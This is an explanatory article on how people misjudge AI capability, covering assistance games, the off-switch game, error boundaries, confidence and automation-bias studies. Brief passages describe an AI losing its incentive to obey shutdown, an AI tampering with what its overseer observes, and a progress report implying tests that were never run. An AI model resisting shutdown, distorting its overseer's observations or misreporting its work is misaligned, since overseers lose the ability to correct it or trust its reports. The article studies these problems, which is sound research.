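# Human misjudgments of AI capability in formal models of alignment

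## What alignment models assume people know about the AI

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves want. Much of the theory consists of small mathematical models in which a person guides an AI by setting its goal, giving it feedback, working beside it or switching it off. The person in these models usually has an accurate picture of the AI. Real people often do not, so they hand over tasks that the AI will do badly or do tasks themselves that it would have done well. A person's *capability belief* is what they think an AI can do, how reliably it does it and what information it has. This belief can be wrong in either direction, and when it is, the person's guidance no longer means what the model assumes it means.

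### Rewards and feedback

Most of these models build on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. At each step the world is in some state and an agent picks an action. The agent then receives a number called the reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

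A Markov decision process takes the reward as given, but specifying the reward is the hard part of alignment because people are bad at writing down what they want. One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI watches a person act and infers which reward would make those actions sensible. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the conventional method for language models. People rate outputs with a thumbs-up or choose between two of them, and developers train the system to produce outputs that win approval. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) call this signal an imperfect proxy because it tends to neglect the later consequences of individual decisions. The signal also depends on what the rater believes about the system. Someone who thinks an AI looked up a figure may approve an answer that they would reject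 if they knew it had guessed.

### The assistance game

An assistance game puts the person inside the model as a second player. The human and the AI (most of the literature says "robot") receive the same reward, but at the start only the human knows what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea its standard form, and many writers still use their abbreviation, CIRL, for the whole framework. Their game has these parts:

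- a set of world states *S*;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the AI;
- transition probabilities *T*, which give the chance of each next state after a pair of actions;
- a reward function *R* with a hidden parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants;
- a prior *P*₀, the probabilities of each starting state and each θ before play begins;
- a discount factor γ, which sets the weight of later rewards.

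Only the human observes θ. At every step, both the human and the AI see the state, act, receive the reward, and see what the other did. The AI can therefore learn about θ from the human's choices, and the human has a reason to make choices that teach it. But the definition lists only one version of each item, so the human plans with the AI's true action set and the true *T*. The definition therefore cannot represent a human who thinks the AI is stronger or weaker than it is.

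The paper's example, in which a human and an AI make office supplies, shows how much this matters. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The AI sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If she ignored the AI, she would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5. But her two items are worth little compared with the AI's output, and they serve mainly to show the AI what she prefers. At θ = 0.49, two staples would be worth slightly more to her than one of each, but the AI would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

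Those fractions come from the AI's abilities. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), a mixed pair followed by 50 of each is worth 51, and the two are equal at θ = 41/92. Suppose the human mistakenly believes the AI can make only 60 of a single item. She will then prefer the mixed pair for any θ from about 0.18 to 0.82. If θ is 0.3, she makes one of each, the AI concludes that she is nearly indifferent, and they end up with 51 instead of the 64.4 that two staples would have led to. If she instead believes the AI can make 200 of one item, she never makes the mixed pair, and at θ = 0.48 they lose about 3 as a result. In both cases the AI reasons correctly given the rules of the game, and the human acts sensibly given what she believes.

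The general theory has the same dependence. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the value of each human action depends on the AI's conditional plan, which specifies how the AI will respond to whatever the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the AI's belief about θ. To follow her policy in that pair, the human has to track the AI's current belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that she can do this because both players know the prior and can compute the AI's updated belief under any given human policy.

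The human and the AI must each know the prior and also know that the other knows it. A mixed pair signals near-indifference only if the AI can rely on the human to know about the 90 staples, and she can rely on the AI to assume that she knows. Game theorists call this *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) contrasts it with a weaker condition, in which every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late while each thinks that she alone knows. Once a student says so aloud, they all know that they all know. Assistance games assume that the AI's abilities are common knowledge from the start, as the instructor's lateness is after the announcement.

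### When the two sides do not match

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged how much they had assumed. Their optimal pair is the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ, and they call programming both players to follow such a scheme "clearly infeasible in reality". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell compared the human to an encoder, who turns preferences into actions, and the AI to a decoder. A clever code can carry a lot of information, but if the encoder and decoder use different codes, the AI's behavior can be arbitrarily bad.

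Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give an example in which an AI must learn from one demonstration whether people may walk on the grass. It already knows that they may walk on the pavement. A *literal* human walks to her goal, and if grass is allowed she is as likely to cross it as to go round. A *pedagogic* human chooses her route to teach the AI, so if grass is allowed she always walks on it. An AI that starts at even odds and sees her keep to the pavement lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third if it assumes she is literal, and to zero if it assumes she is pedagogic. Under the pedagogic assumption, it therefore rules out the grass even if she didn't know she was teaching it.

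Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with shared payoffs, an AI that mistakes a literal human for a teacher does at least as badly as one that reads a teaching human literally. They also tested this on demonstrations from sixty online participants, some of whom knew that a learner would see what they did. The AI that assumed teaching again did worse than the literal one when people were not teaching. It had no advantage even when they were, because real teachers did not behave as the model assumed.

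A deeper objection to CIRL dates from 2016, soon after the framework appeared. An AI that plays its half of the optimal pair treats every human action as optimal play, even when its own model of the world shows that people do not play that way. For example, someone may want to solve a puzzle but be unable to do it without a hint. The AI can predict that she will give up if it stays silent. But CIRL assumes that a person who cared about the puzzle would have solved it, so the AI takes her giving up as evidence that she does not care, and it never offers a hint if giving one carries any penalty. Small random mistakes do less harm, since the AI still moves towards the right reward. A false belief about the AI's capability is like the puzzle case, because the AI might have ample evidence that a person underrates it and still interpret her instructions as if she did not.

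One remedy is to stop assuming optimal joint play. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), Rohin Shah and colleagues did this in 2020 because humans will not always act on optimal joint policies. Their AI starts with a belief about how people would respond to each policy it might adopt, then chooses the policy that does best given that belief. This answers the 2016 objection in principle, but the designer still has to get the belief right. The choice of human model has large effects. For *AssistanceZero* (2025), researchers trained assistants for a building task with eight different human models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with rational or near-rational partners did worst, although all the humans in that comparison were simulated.

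Another remedy is to let the players learn their policies through experience, without agreeing on a strategy beforehand. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human and assistant learn separately over repeated play, and in the long run their total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed joint policy would have achieved. The guarantee requires the human to follow the paper's learning algorithm, which is also a demanding assumption about people.

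### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the assistance game to a single decision to study when an AI would leave its own off switch working. The AI is considering an action but is uncertain of the action's value to the human, *U*. It can act at once, which yields *U*, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it, which yields *U*, or switch the AI off, which yields 0. Waiting for the human's decision is a form of *deference*.

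The human knows *U*. If she is rational, she permits the action whenever *U* is at least zero, so an AI that waits gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 7 on average. Waiting is worth 9 on average, because the human stops the action in the one case in ten where it is worth −20. The paper proves that, in general, waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

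All of that advantage comes from the human's knowledge of *U*, which combines how much she wants each outcome with a forecast of which outcome this AI will bring about if she lets it proceed. The model assumes she knows both. It seems fair to credit people with some insight into their own wishes, but crediting them with accurate forecasts of a machine's performance is a much bigger step.

The paper allows for human error. Its *noisily rational* human permits the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If she is erratic enough and the AI is confident enough, the AI does better not to ask. For example, a self-driving car should not give a toddler passenger an off switch. But mistakes in this formula are random and become rare as the stakes rise, whereas someone who wrongly thinks that an AI is hopeless at a task will stop it every time, even when the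 stakes are highest.

The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (corrigibility is an AI's readiness to accept correction or shutdown) shows that the result can also fail if the game lasts several rounds, if the human makes mistakes or if giving feedback has a cost. In one of the post's examples, a human approves a plan with subtly harmful consequences, and an AI that assumes she is rational takes her approval as proof that the plan was good and acts on that conclusion. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) places the fault in the AI instead, describing scenarios in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Both are cases of *misspecification*, a gap between an assumed model and the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for future work the case of a human who is unsure of the AI's plans. They also noted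 in a footnote that the human and the AI may hold different information, a possibility that later off-switch games with private information include.

### Four kinds of error

*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) says that people "will not know everything about robots" and will make inferences about them. Those inferences can fail at four points, each corresponding to a different part of the assistance game.

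A person can be wrong about **what the AI can do**. In the formal game, this is an error about the AI's action set or about *T*. For example, the human expected 60 staples from a machine that could make 90. People who overestimate the AI give it work it will get wrong, while those who underestimate it keep work it would have got right.

People can be wrong about what the AI knows. In CIRL, both players see the whole state, and only the human's reward parameter θ is hidden from the AI. In practice, an AI may have seen more or less than its user. A user who assumes her assistant has read this morning's email will not mention that the meeting has moved. A driver who does not realise the navigation system has live traffic data will reject a sensible detour.

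People can be wrong about **how the AI will interpret an instruction**, which in a game-theoretic model is an error about the AI's policy. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022), a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a notepad or a marker, without knowing the robot's convention for which movements indicate which object. Some users expect a system to interpret more than it does, and drop hints that it ignores. Others expect it to interpret less than it does, and find that it has learned from something they did without thinking.

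Finally, people can be wrong about **what the AI has just done**. Standard CIRL rules this out by letting each player see the other's actions. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), the AI can tamper with what the human sees, and one type of human "observes naively", meaning she interprets her observations as if the AI had not interfered. People can also make this mistake when the AI hasn't interfered. For example, a manager may believe an AI ran tests that it never ran because its progress report sounded confident, or miss work that it did because the report was terse.

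These errors can occur separately. A doctor may judge a diagnostic system's skill correctly but not know that it lacks the latest scan.

### When a wrong belief changes the decision

Suppose an action gains 10 if the AI gets it right and loses 20 if it gets it wrong, and the AI is right with probability *q*. The human in the original off-switch game would know whether the AI was right, but an ordinary supervisor has only a belief about *q*. Letting the AI proceed is worth 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*) = 30*q* − 20 on average, and stopping it is worth 0. The supervisor should therefore allow the action only if *q* exceeds 2/3. For a gain *G* and a loss *L*, the threshold is *L*/(*G* + *L*).

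| True *q* | Believed *q* | Decision | Average result | Result with a correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | stop | 0 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | allow | −2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | allow | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.68 | 0.65 | stop | 0 | 0.4 |

In the first row, an underestimate leads the supervisor to stop a good action and forgo 7. In the second, an overestimate of the same size leads them to allow a bad action and lose 2. The first loss is larger only because 0.9 is further from 2/3 than 0.6 is, and other numbers could reverse the order. An error of any size causes no loss if the estimate and the true value are on the same side of the threshold. A small error that crosses the threshold causes only a small loss, because the true value must be close to the threshold.

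That holds for one decision at fixed stakes. The supervisor in the third row believes 0.7 when the truth is 0.95, but at these stakes the error does not change the decision. If the loss rises from 20 to 40, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the same belief makes the supervisor stop an action worth 7.5 on average.

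## How people form beliefs about what an AI can do

The supervisor in that example had to estimate one number, the probability *q* that the AI would get an action right. In practice, *q* changes from case to case. A medical classifier may be nearly always right about younger patients and often wrong about older ones, and a doctor who knows only its average accuracy will trust it too little on the first group and too much on the second. She needs a *mental model* of the system that lets her predict where it will fail. People form mental models from the few answers they have seen, how sure those answers sound, and how the work feels to them. All of these can mislead people, and researchers have measured by how much.

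### Learning where an AI fails

The line between the cases an AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong is its *error boundary*. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) treats the boundary as a function *f* that takes an input and the AI's output and returns true if the output is correct. The user's mental model is a second function, *m*, which returns true for the inputs on which she trusts the AI. The user misjudges the AI wherever the two functions differ. Some difference may be unavoidable, because *m* can use only what she can see. A doctor may know that a patient skips his medication, which is not in his records, while the AI has test results that she has not read.

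Bansal and colleagues used a game to study how people learn the boundary between what an AI gets right and what it gets wrong. Objects move down an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin labels each one as defective or not. The player can accept the label or press a "compute" button that always finds the right answer. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The true labels are random, so players can't get better at the task itself and can make money only by working out where Marvin fails.

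In one player's game, Marvin failed on small circles. After losing money, she learned to reject small red circles, but she kept accepting small blue ones until she lost money on those too. She then made a mistake on another red one before working out that Marvin failed on small circles of any color. She made most of her mistakes before round 45.

The researchers hired 25 online workers for each version of the game. Players earned less when the rule behind Marvin's errors had more parts, and generally less when the objects had more visible features. They also did worse when the errors were more random. If Marvin never failed outside the boundary, players' choices improved with time, even when it sometimes succeeded inside. But when it failed on 85% of the objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside, the share of players choosing well stayed close to half. The payoffs may explain part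 of this. With a 15% failure rate, accepting Marvin's answer outside the boundary earned only 1 cent on average instead of 4, so players had little to gain from finding the pattern. The researchers also inferred beliefs from choices, but a cautious player may press "compute" even when she thinks Marvin is probably right.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) studied AI partners in a combat game. The researchers deliberately gave the AIs flaws. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood such a flaw could draw the enemy elsewhere and keep using the AI. The researchers concluded that a simpler, less capable AI may sometimes be a better partner than a more capable one that is hard to predict.

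Marvin's players saw the result of each choice at once. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) examines what people learn when the result comes late and two AIs have contributed to it. Its 26 participants commanded one side in a seven-minute naval game, dividing five aircraft between attack and defense with an AI adviser for each. After a bad result, participants often failed to identify the decisions that had caused it. They tended to blame one of the advisers and to revise decisions that had little to do with the failure. Someone who does this can end up underrating one AI and overrating the other. The advisers were hard to judge because they were well trained in the medium and hard games and poorly trained in the easy ones, so a poor score could easily follow good advice.

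### When an update moves the errors

A person's accurate beliefs about an AI may become wrong when the developer changes it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who has spent a year with an AI that predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Because she still trusts it on them, she now makes wrong decisions about patients on whom she used to be right.

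In one experiment, players labeled 150 objects with an AI called Marvin, whose accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. For one group, Marvin's errors after the update were a subset of its earlier ones. It might, for example, go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small blue squares. For another group, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. Players in this second group scored lower than players whose Marvin never improved.

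The effect can be large under the game's payoffs. A player who has learned the old boundary perfectly accepts the 80 objects out of 100 that Marvin gets right and earns 320 cents. If Marvin's accuracy then rises to 85%, but all 15 of its remaining errors fall among those 80 objects, a player who carries on as before gains 260 cents on the 65 correct labels and loses 240 on the 15 wrong ones. She earns 20 cents, which is 300 less than before the change. If she had learned the new boundary, she would have earned 340 cents, or 20 more than before.

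Standard training does nothing to stop a new version of a model from failing on cases the previous version got right, because it rewards only overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues measured the problem with a *compatibility score*, the fraction of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000, to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The second version always performed better, yet its compatibility score was between 0.40 and 0.76. Penalizing new errors during training raised the score, at first with little loss of performance.

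### Generalizing from one answer

Marvin's players had dozens of rounds on one narrow task, but someone who uses a general-purpose language model may see it answer a question about tax and then have to decide whether to trust it on contract law. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people use to make this inference the *human generalization function*. If *b*(*x*) is a person's belief that the model will answer question *x* correctly, then *b*(*x* | *x*′) is her belief after she sees its answer to a different question *x*′. The function describes how this updated belief depends on *x*, *x*′ and the answer she saw.

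Researchers used a survey to estimate how seeing an AI's response to one question changes people's beliefs about whether it can answer another. Respondents gave the probability that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw a model's response to a different question and could revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led nobody to revise their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would. They collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

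People generalized in fairly regular ways. Given a pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and a pair that did not, BERT scored the former higher 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a predictor that knew only whether the AI had answered the first question in each pair correctly. BERT's predictions also suggest that people give failures more weight than successes. On average, it predicted a 0.46 probability that a wrong answer would change a belief, compared with 0.32 for a right answer. In one example, people learned little about whether the AI could do chemistry from a correct answer to an easy question about color, but a wrong answer made them doubt that it could. People can underestimate an AI this way, because a system can fail at something easy and still be good at something hard.

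Users' generalizations can also make a stronger model less useful than a weaker one. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model learns to give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. A user who tries the second concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If she asks equal numbers of each, a third of its answers are wrong.

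Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models on how well people's predicted beliefs about each model matched its actual successes and failures. They varied the weight on failures to represent different stakes. When the stakes were low enough that a user should rely on a model she thought more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When the stakes required 99%, it had the worst, 0.379. Their explanation is that when a model answers more questions correctly, people expect it to do better on all questions, including those it will get wrong.

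That reversal is weaker evidence than it first appears. At the 99% setting, the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the beliefs were BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing a single answer. The score at that setting almost entirely reflects how much people would doubt a model's wrong answers, on average. A score near 0.38 therefore means that people would give wrong answers about a 60% chance of being right, and this was about as true of the weakest models as of GPT-4. There is much stronger evidence that people expect too much of a model where it fails than that they do so more with better models.

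### Confidence in a single answer

Users can also judge each answer as it comes, usually from its wording. The probability that a language model assigns to its chosen answer is a more informative signal, but most interfaces do not show it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this probability with how confident 301 American participants were in the models' answers. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia.

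One measure of judgment is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The probabilities that the three models internally assigned to their answers separated right from wrong fairly well, scoring between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, scoring between 0.59 and 0.60.

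Participants were also too confident overall on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the full range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right and PaLM2 only 50%. Someone who gives every answer an 85% chance of being right looks badly overconfident on such a set, but might be about right in everyday use, where more of the questions are easy. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for participants' inability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

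In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open their explanations with a statement that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and varied the length of the explanations. People's confidence followed the stated certainty, as it should. It also rose with length, even though longer explanations did not improve their judgment. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the statement of certainty. When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became noticeably more accurate. So users can interpret expressions of doubt, and much of the problem is that ordinary explanations leave them out when they should include them.

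### Developers' beliefs about their own speed

People also form beliefs about how much an AI helps them. These are harder to check, because hardly anyone does the same job both with and without the AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of AI's help to programmers, run at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in early 2025.

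| Source of estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 39% more time. But even at the lower end, the developers would have overestimated the benefit by 22 percentage points when they looked back. Doing the work had barely changed their estimates. They finished each task under only one condition, so they never saw how long it would have taken under the other and had little evidence to correct an impression of speed.

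Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the rest. They warned against applying the result to other settings, since these developers knew their code unusually well and their projects had high standards. The developers' misjudgment may generalize more widely than the slowdown, because they were experts doing familiar work, had hours of direct experience with the tool, and still thought it sped them up when it slowed them down.

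The follow-up results are much less clear. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI appeared to cut completion times by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR thinks a speedup is likely but calls the data an unreliable guide to its size, because developers' beliefs about AI affected who took part and what they worked on. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, and one avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Lower pay probably made these problems worse.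 The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks for which AI was expected to help most, and if those expectations were even partly right, it underestimates the speedup.

Self-reports from 2026 are far higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) found a median reported speedup of 3 times, which would mean finishing a task in a third of the time. The same workers' median estimate of how much AI had increased the *value* of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset.

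The difference between the survey's numbers and the trial's is not a reliable measure of overestimation. The two groups did different work, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The survey itself contains better reasons to doubt the reported gains. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The researchers could inspect public work from two of them, and were confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made them more accurate, but acknowledges that they may have overcorrected and now underrate the tools.

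In the 2025 trial, people overestimated AI's help when it was slowing them down. By 2026 AI probably did help, but the evidence is not enough to tell how much people still overestimate the benefit.

### Uneven and fast-changing abilities

One reason accurate beliefs about current AI are especially hard to form is that its ability is uneven, even between tasks that look alike to a person. In data from Vafa and colleagues, the language model Llama-2 correctly tracked which soccer players had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed a nearly identical one. It also correctly calculated how much of an extra $100 of income a household would spend, but got basic arithmetic wrong. People who saw the first answer in each pair raised their estimate of how likely the model was to get the second right.

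Most benchmarks report an average, which gives people little help in judging when they can rely on a model. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposes looking instead for the hardest set of questions that a model answers without a single error. Researchers corrected existing benchmarks for this purpose, including six in mathematics that range from one-step sums to high school problems. A model that can solve some of the hard problems may still make occasional mistakes on the easy ones, and those mistakes matter more to a user who wants to stop checking its work.

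A model with a good average can also be inconsistent on a single kind of question. Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, but gets only 85% of them right every time when a user repeats them with slight changes. A user could then see a correct answer on roughly one question in ten, conclude that the model can handle that kind of question, and get a wrong answer to the next one like it. This resembles the version of Marvin that failed at random on both sides of the boundary, whose pattern players could hardly learn.

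The other difficulty is that AI capabilities can change faster than people update their beliefs. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. If a later agent succeeded on 40%, someone still relying on the first figure would underestimate the best agent's success rate by a factor of 16. The technical workers in METR's survey gave a median estimate that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026.

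Out-of-date beliefs of this kind mostly lead people to underestimate AI, whereas the doctor with the updated classifier trusted it too much. These underestimates can also be slow to correct, because people seldom give an AI a job they expect it to fail, so they do not see it succeed. An overestimate at least leads people to try the system, but trying it may not be enough to correct the belief, as the developers in the first METR trial show.

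Research findings go out of date in the same way. The experiments on generalization and confidence used models that are now several generations old, and METR measured the 19% slowdown with tools from early 2025. A manager who cited that figure in late 2026 as a reason to keep AI away from experienced programmers would be relying on a result that METR no longer expects to hold.

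## How misjudged ability leads to over-reliance and under-reliance

A wrong belief about an AI causes harm only when someone acts on it. A person can accept an AI's output, check it first, override it, or ignore the AI altogether. *Over-reliance* means accepting an output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting, or never asking for, one that is right. A mistaken belief about capability can cause either, but so can a heavy workload, and a remedy for one cause may not address the other.

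### From belief to action

Checking is worth the effort when the AI is wrong often enough and its errors cost enough. Suppose again that a right answer gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*, and that the user believes the AI is right with probability *q*. Checking costs her *c* in effort, and it catches and corrects a wrong answer with probability *v*. It improves the result only when the AI is wrong and she catches the error, and the improvement is then *G* + *L*. She should therefore check whenever

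(1 − *q*) × *v* × (*G* + *L*) > *c*.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a right answer gains 10, a wrong one loses 20, and a check catches and corrects 80% of errors. Ana thinks the AI is right 90% of the time. She expects a check to save 2.4 on average, but she values the time it takes at 3, so she accepts every answer unchecked. Ben knows the true rate and expects a check to save 4.8, but he is busier and values the time at 6, so he also accepts every answer unchecked. If someone tells them both the true rate, Ana starts checking, but Ben still doesn't.

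*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates agents who can work alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or spend effort checking it. It measures what agents believe about the AI separately from whether they use its answers unchecked, so it can represent people whose reliance on the AI doesn't match their belief about it.

Over-reliance can therefore arise without any mistaken belief. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this for a simpler choice between accepting the AI's answer and working out one's own. A rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever *P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − λ/(*G* + *L*), where *P*(AI) and *P*(H) are the probabilities that the AI and the person are right, *G* is the gain from a right answer, *L* is the loss from a wrong one, and λ is the effort of working out her own answer, measured in the same units. If *G*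 and *L* are both 10 and λ is 2, someone who is right 90% of the time will accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 80% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on who bears the effort and the losses. It is a sensible trade if she bears both, but a doctor who makes it saves herself effort while her patients bear most of the losses.

AI advice can also discourage people from gathering evidence. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who receives the advice before choosing how much evidence to gather herself. She may gather less, which can make her final decisions worse than they would have been without the AI, even though she weighs the cost of information rationally.

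### Automation bias

Researchers studied over-reliance in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished *misuse* of automation, relying on it too much, from *disuse*, neglecting it when it would help. In the same decade, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who ran experiments on simulated flights, described *automation bias*, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own checking.

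The bias produces two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a pilot misses a drift off course that she would have noticed if she had been watching the instruments.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. They also described a related problem, *complacency*, in which people monitor an automated task poorly because other tasks compete for their attention. They argued that attention is central to both problems.

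Omission errors remain a concern with current systems. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI in clinics, describes clinicians' tendency to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, whether or not they know that the tool misses cases. But the recent experiments described below all measure commission errors, which are easier to stage because a researcher can give people a wrong answer and count how many accept it.

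### Doctors with wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Half the doctors could see the model's ordinary advice, and the other half could see advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The doctors who could see the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 20. Since the errors were in only half the cases, the loss on those cases was probably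 about twice as large.

Some of that gap may come from good advice raising the comparison group's scores above what the doctors would have managed alone, rather than from over-reliance. Even with 20 hours of training, doctors still did much worse when the advice was bad. The trial had no untrained doctors, so we can't tell from it whether the training helped.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors each answer 16 questions. After answering each one, the doctors read an answer with citations from a system built on Llama 4 and could revise their own. Recording the first answer made it possible to distinguish cases where the AI did harm from cases where it failed to help. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched 64% of the time.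 When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept their answer 65% of the time. The doctors therefore failed at almost the same rate in both situations (36% and 35%), but the first was far more common, so there were 61 cases of under-reliance and only 17 of over-reliance.

The doctors also judged whether each citation supported the AI's answer. Among doctors who were right when the AI was wrong, those who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and doctors already inclined to switch may have been more willing to see support in the citations. Still, the doctors who saw support misjudged the evidence rather than failing to check it.

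Estimates of how often doctors follow wrong advice vary widely, partly because researchers divide by different totals. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI answer did harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate among its errors was 10%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of about 7% in another pathology task, also out of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right.

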